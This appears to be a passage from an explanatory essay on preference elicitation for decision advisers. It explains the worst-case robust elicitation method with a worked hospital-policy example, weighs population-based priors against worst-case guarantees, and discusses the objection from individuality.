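An adviser can avoid relying on types by using no population distribution. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, keep every utility function consistent with the user's answers, without treating any as more likely than the others. They recommend the option whose worst-case utility across these functions is highest. They also study a version that minimises worst-case regret.

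Suppose a hospital has to choose one of three policies. Its director gives a weight of w to lives saved and 1 − w to equal access, and w could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Lives saved | Equal access | Guaranteed utility before any answer | Guaranteed utility if the director prefers X to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

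Before any answers, the method recommends Y. If the director says she prefers X to Z, w must be at least 0.5, and the method recommends X. If she prefers Z, it recommends Z, also with a guarantee of 0.7.

The method chooses questions by the same principle. For each possible question, it finds the answer that would help least, then asks the question whose least helpful answer leaves the highest guarantee. Comparing X with Z guarantees 0.7 whichever answer the user gives. Comparing X with Y might leave the guarantee at 0.6, so it is a worse question.

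To allow for errors, Vayanos and colleagues let the answers contradict the utilities by a limited total amount. If the director may be wrong by up to 0.12 when she says she prefers X to Z, w can be as low as 0.4, and the guarantee for X falls from 0.70 to 0.64.

Johnston and colleagues tested the method in the hospital-bed survey described earlier, in which each policy had 16 features. Finding the best question is computationally hard, so they solved about 29,500 optimisation problems in advance, covering every possible series of up to nine answers. The average guaranteed utility of the recommended policy was 0.60 after ten questions chosen by the method and 0.52 after ten random ones.

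The method chooses its questions to raise this guarantee, so the difference shows mainly that the method does what it was designed to do. The guarantee is also calculated from the model and doesn't measure how satisfied people were. The participants' preference for the resulting recommendations, described earlier, is better evidence. But both sets of recommendations used the worst-case rule and neither used other people's answers, so the trial can't show what an adviser gains or loses by ignoring the population.

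The hospital example shows what the loss could be. Policy Y is the safest choice before any answers, but for every value of w either X or Z is better. Suppose 90% of earlier directors had a weight of 0.9 and the rest had a weight of 0.1. An adviser who used this information would recommend X before asking anything, which raises average utility from 0.60 to 0.89 but gives the directors with a weight of 0.1 only 0.46 instead of 0.60. A single question removes most of this conflict when there are two features, but with 16 features, even ten questions can leave many very different utility functions in the set.

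The worst-case method can also misfit a user, because it assumes that her utility is a weighted sum of the listed features. In the trial, the researchers also assumed that no weight is negative. If two features interact for her, or a feature she cares about is missing, her real utility function is outside the set of functions the method allows, and the guarantee doesn't apply to her.

Even so, the method suits the problem Vayanos and colleagues had in mind, helping a Los Angeles agency choose a policy for allocating scarce housing. There are too few similar agencies to learn types from, and a bad recommendation could harm thousands of people. A service with many similar users and low stakes has less reason to ignore what it knows about them.

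### The objection from individuality

Some people will object to sorting users into types even when it works well on average. A patient asks for advice that reflects her own values, and the adviser fills in most of those values from other women's answers. If two women give the same few answers but disagree about everything else, they get the same recommendation.

The usual defence of utility types is that any advice based on a few answers needs some prior. If a woman has valued three of 22 outcomes, the adviser must assume something about the other 19. Using one utility function for everybody takes even less account of the individual. Chajewska, Koller and Parr found that the best choice in their prenatal model depended considerably on a woman's attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome.

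A method that doesn't use other people's answers still needs assumptions. The worst-case method needs a starting set of possible utility functions and a limit on errors. A prior that treats all preferences as equally likely is also an assumption, and usually a poor one, as the tests by Arcanjo and colleagues showed.

This reply seems to justify using a prior, but not every way of using one. A model can be accurate on average and still make a disproportionate share of its errors on people with rare preferences. A similar problem arises in pooled reward learning, where a majority can outvote a minority that cares more. The problem is most serious when the model allows no variation within types, because then even a long interview can't correct the estimate.

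The objection also gives a reason to let users correct the result. Puech and colleagues recommend that a real tutoring system let students see and change the style it has chosen for them. A medical adviser could similarly show a woman the utilities the program has inferred for the outcomes most important to the decision, and offer the full interview if they look wrong. She may notice a misfit that six answers are too few to reveal.
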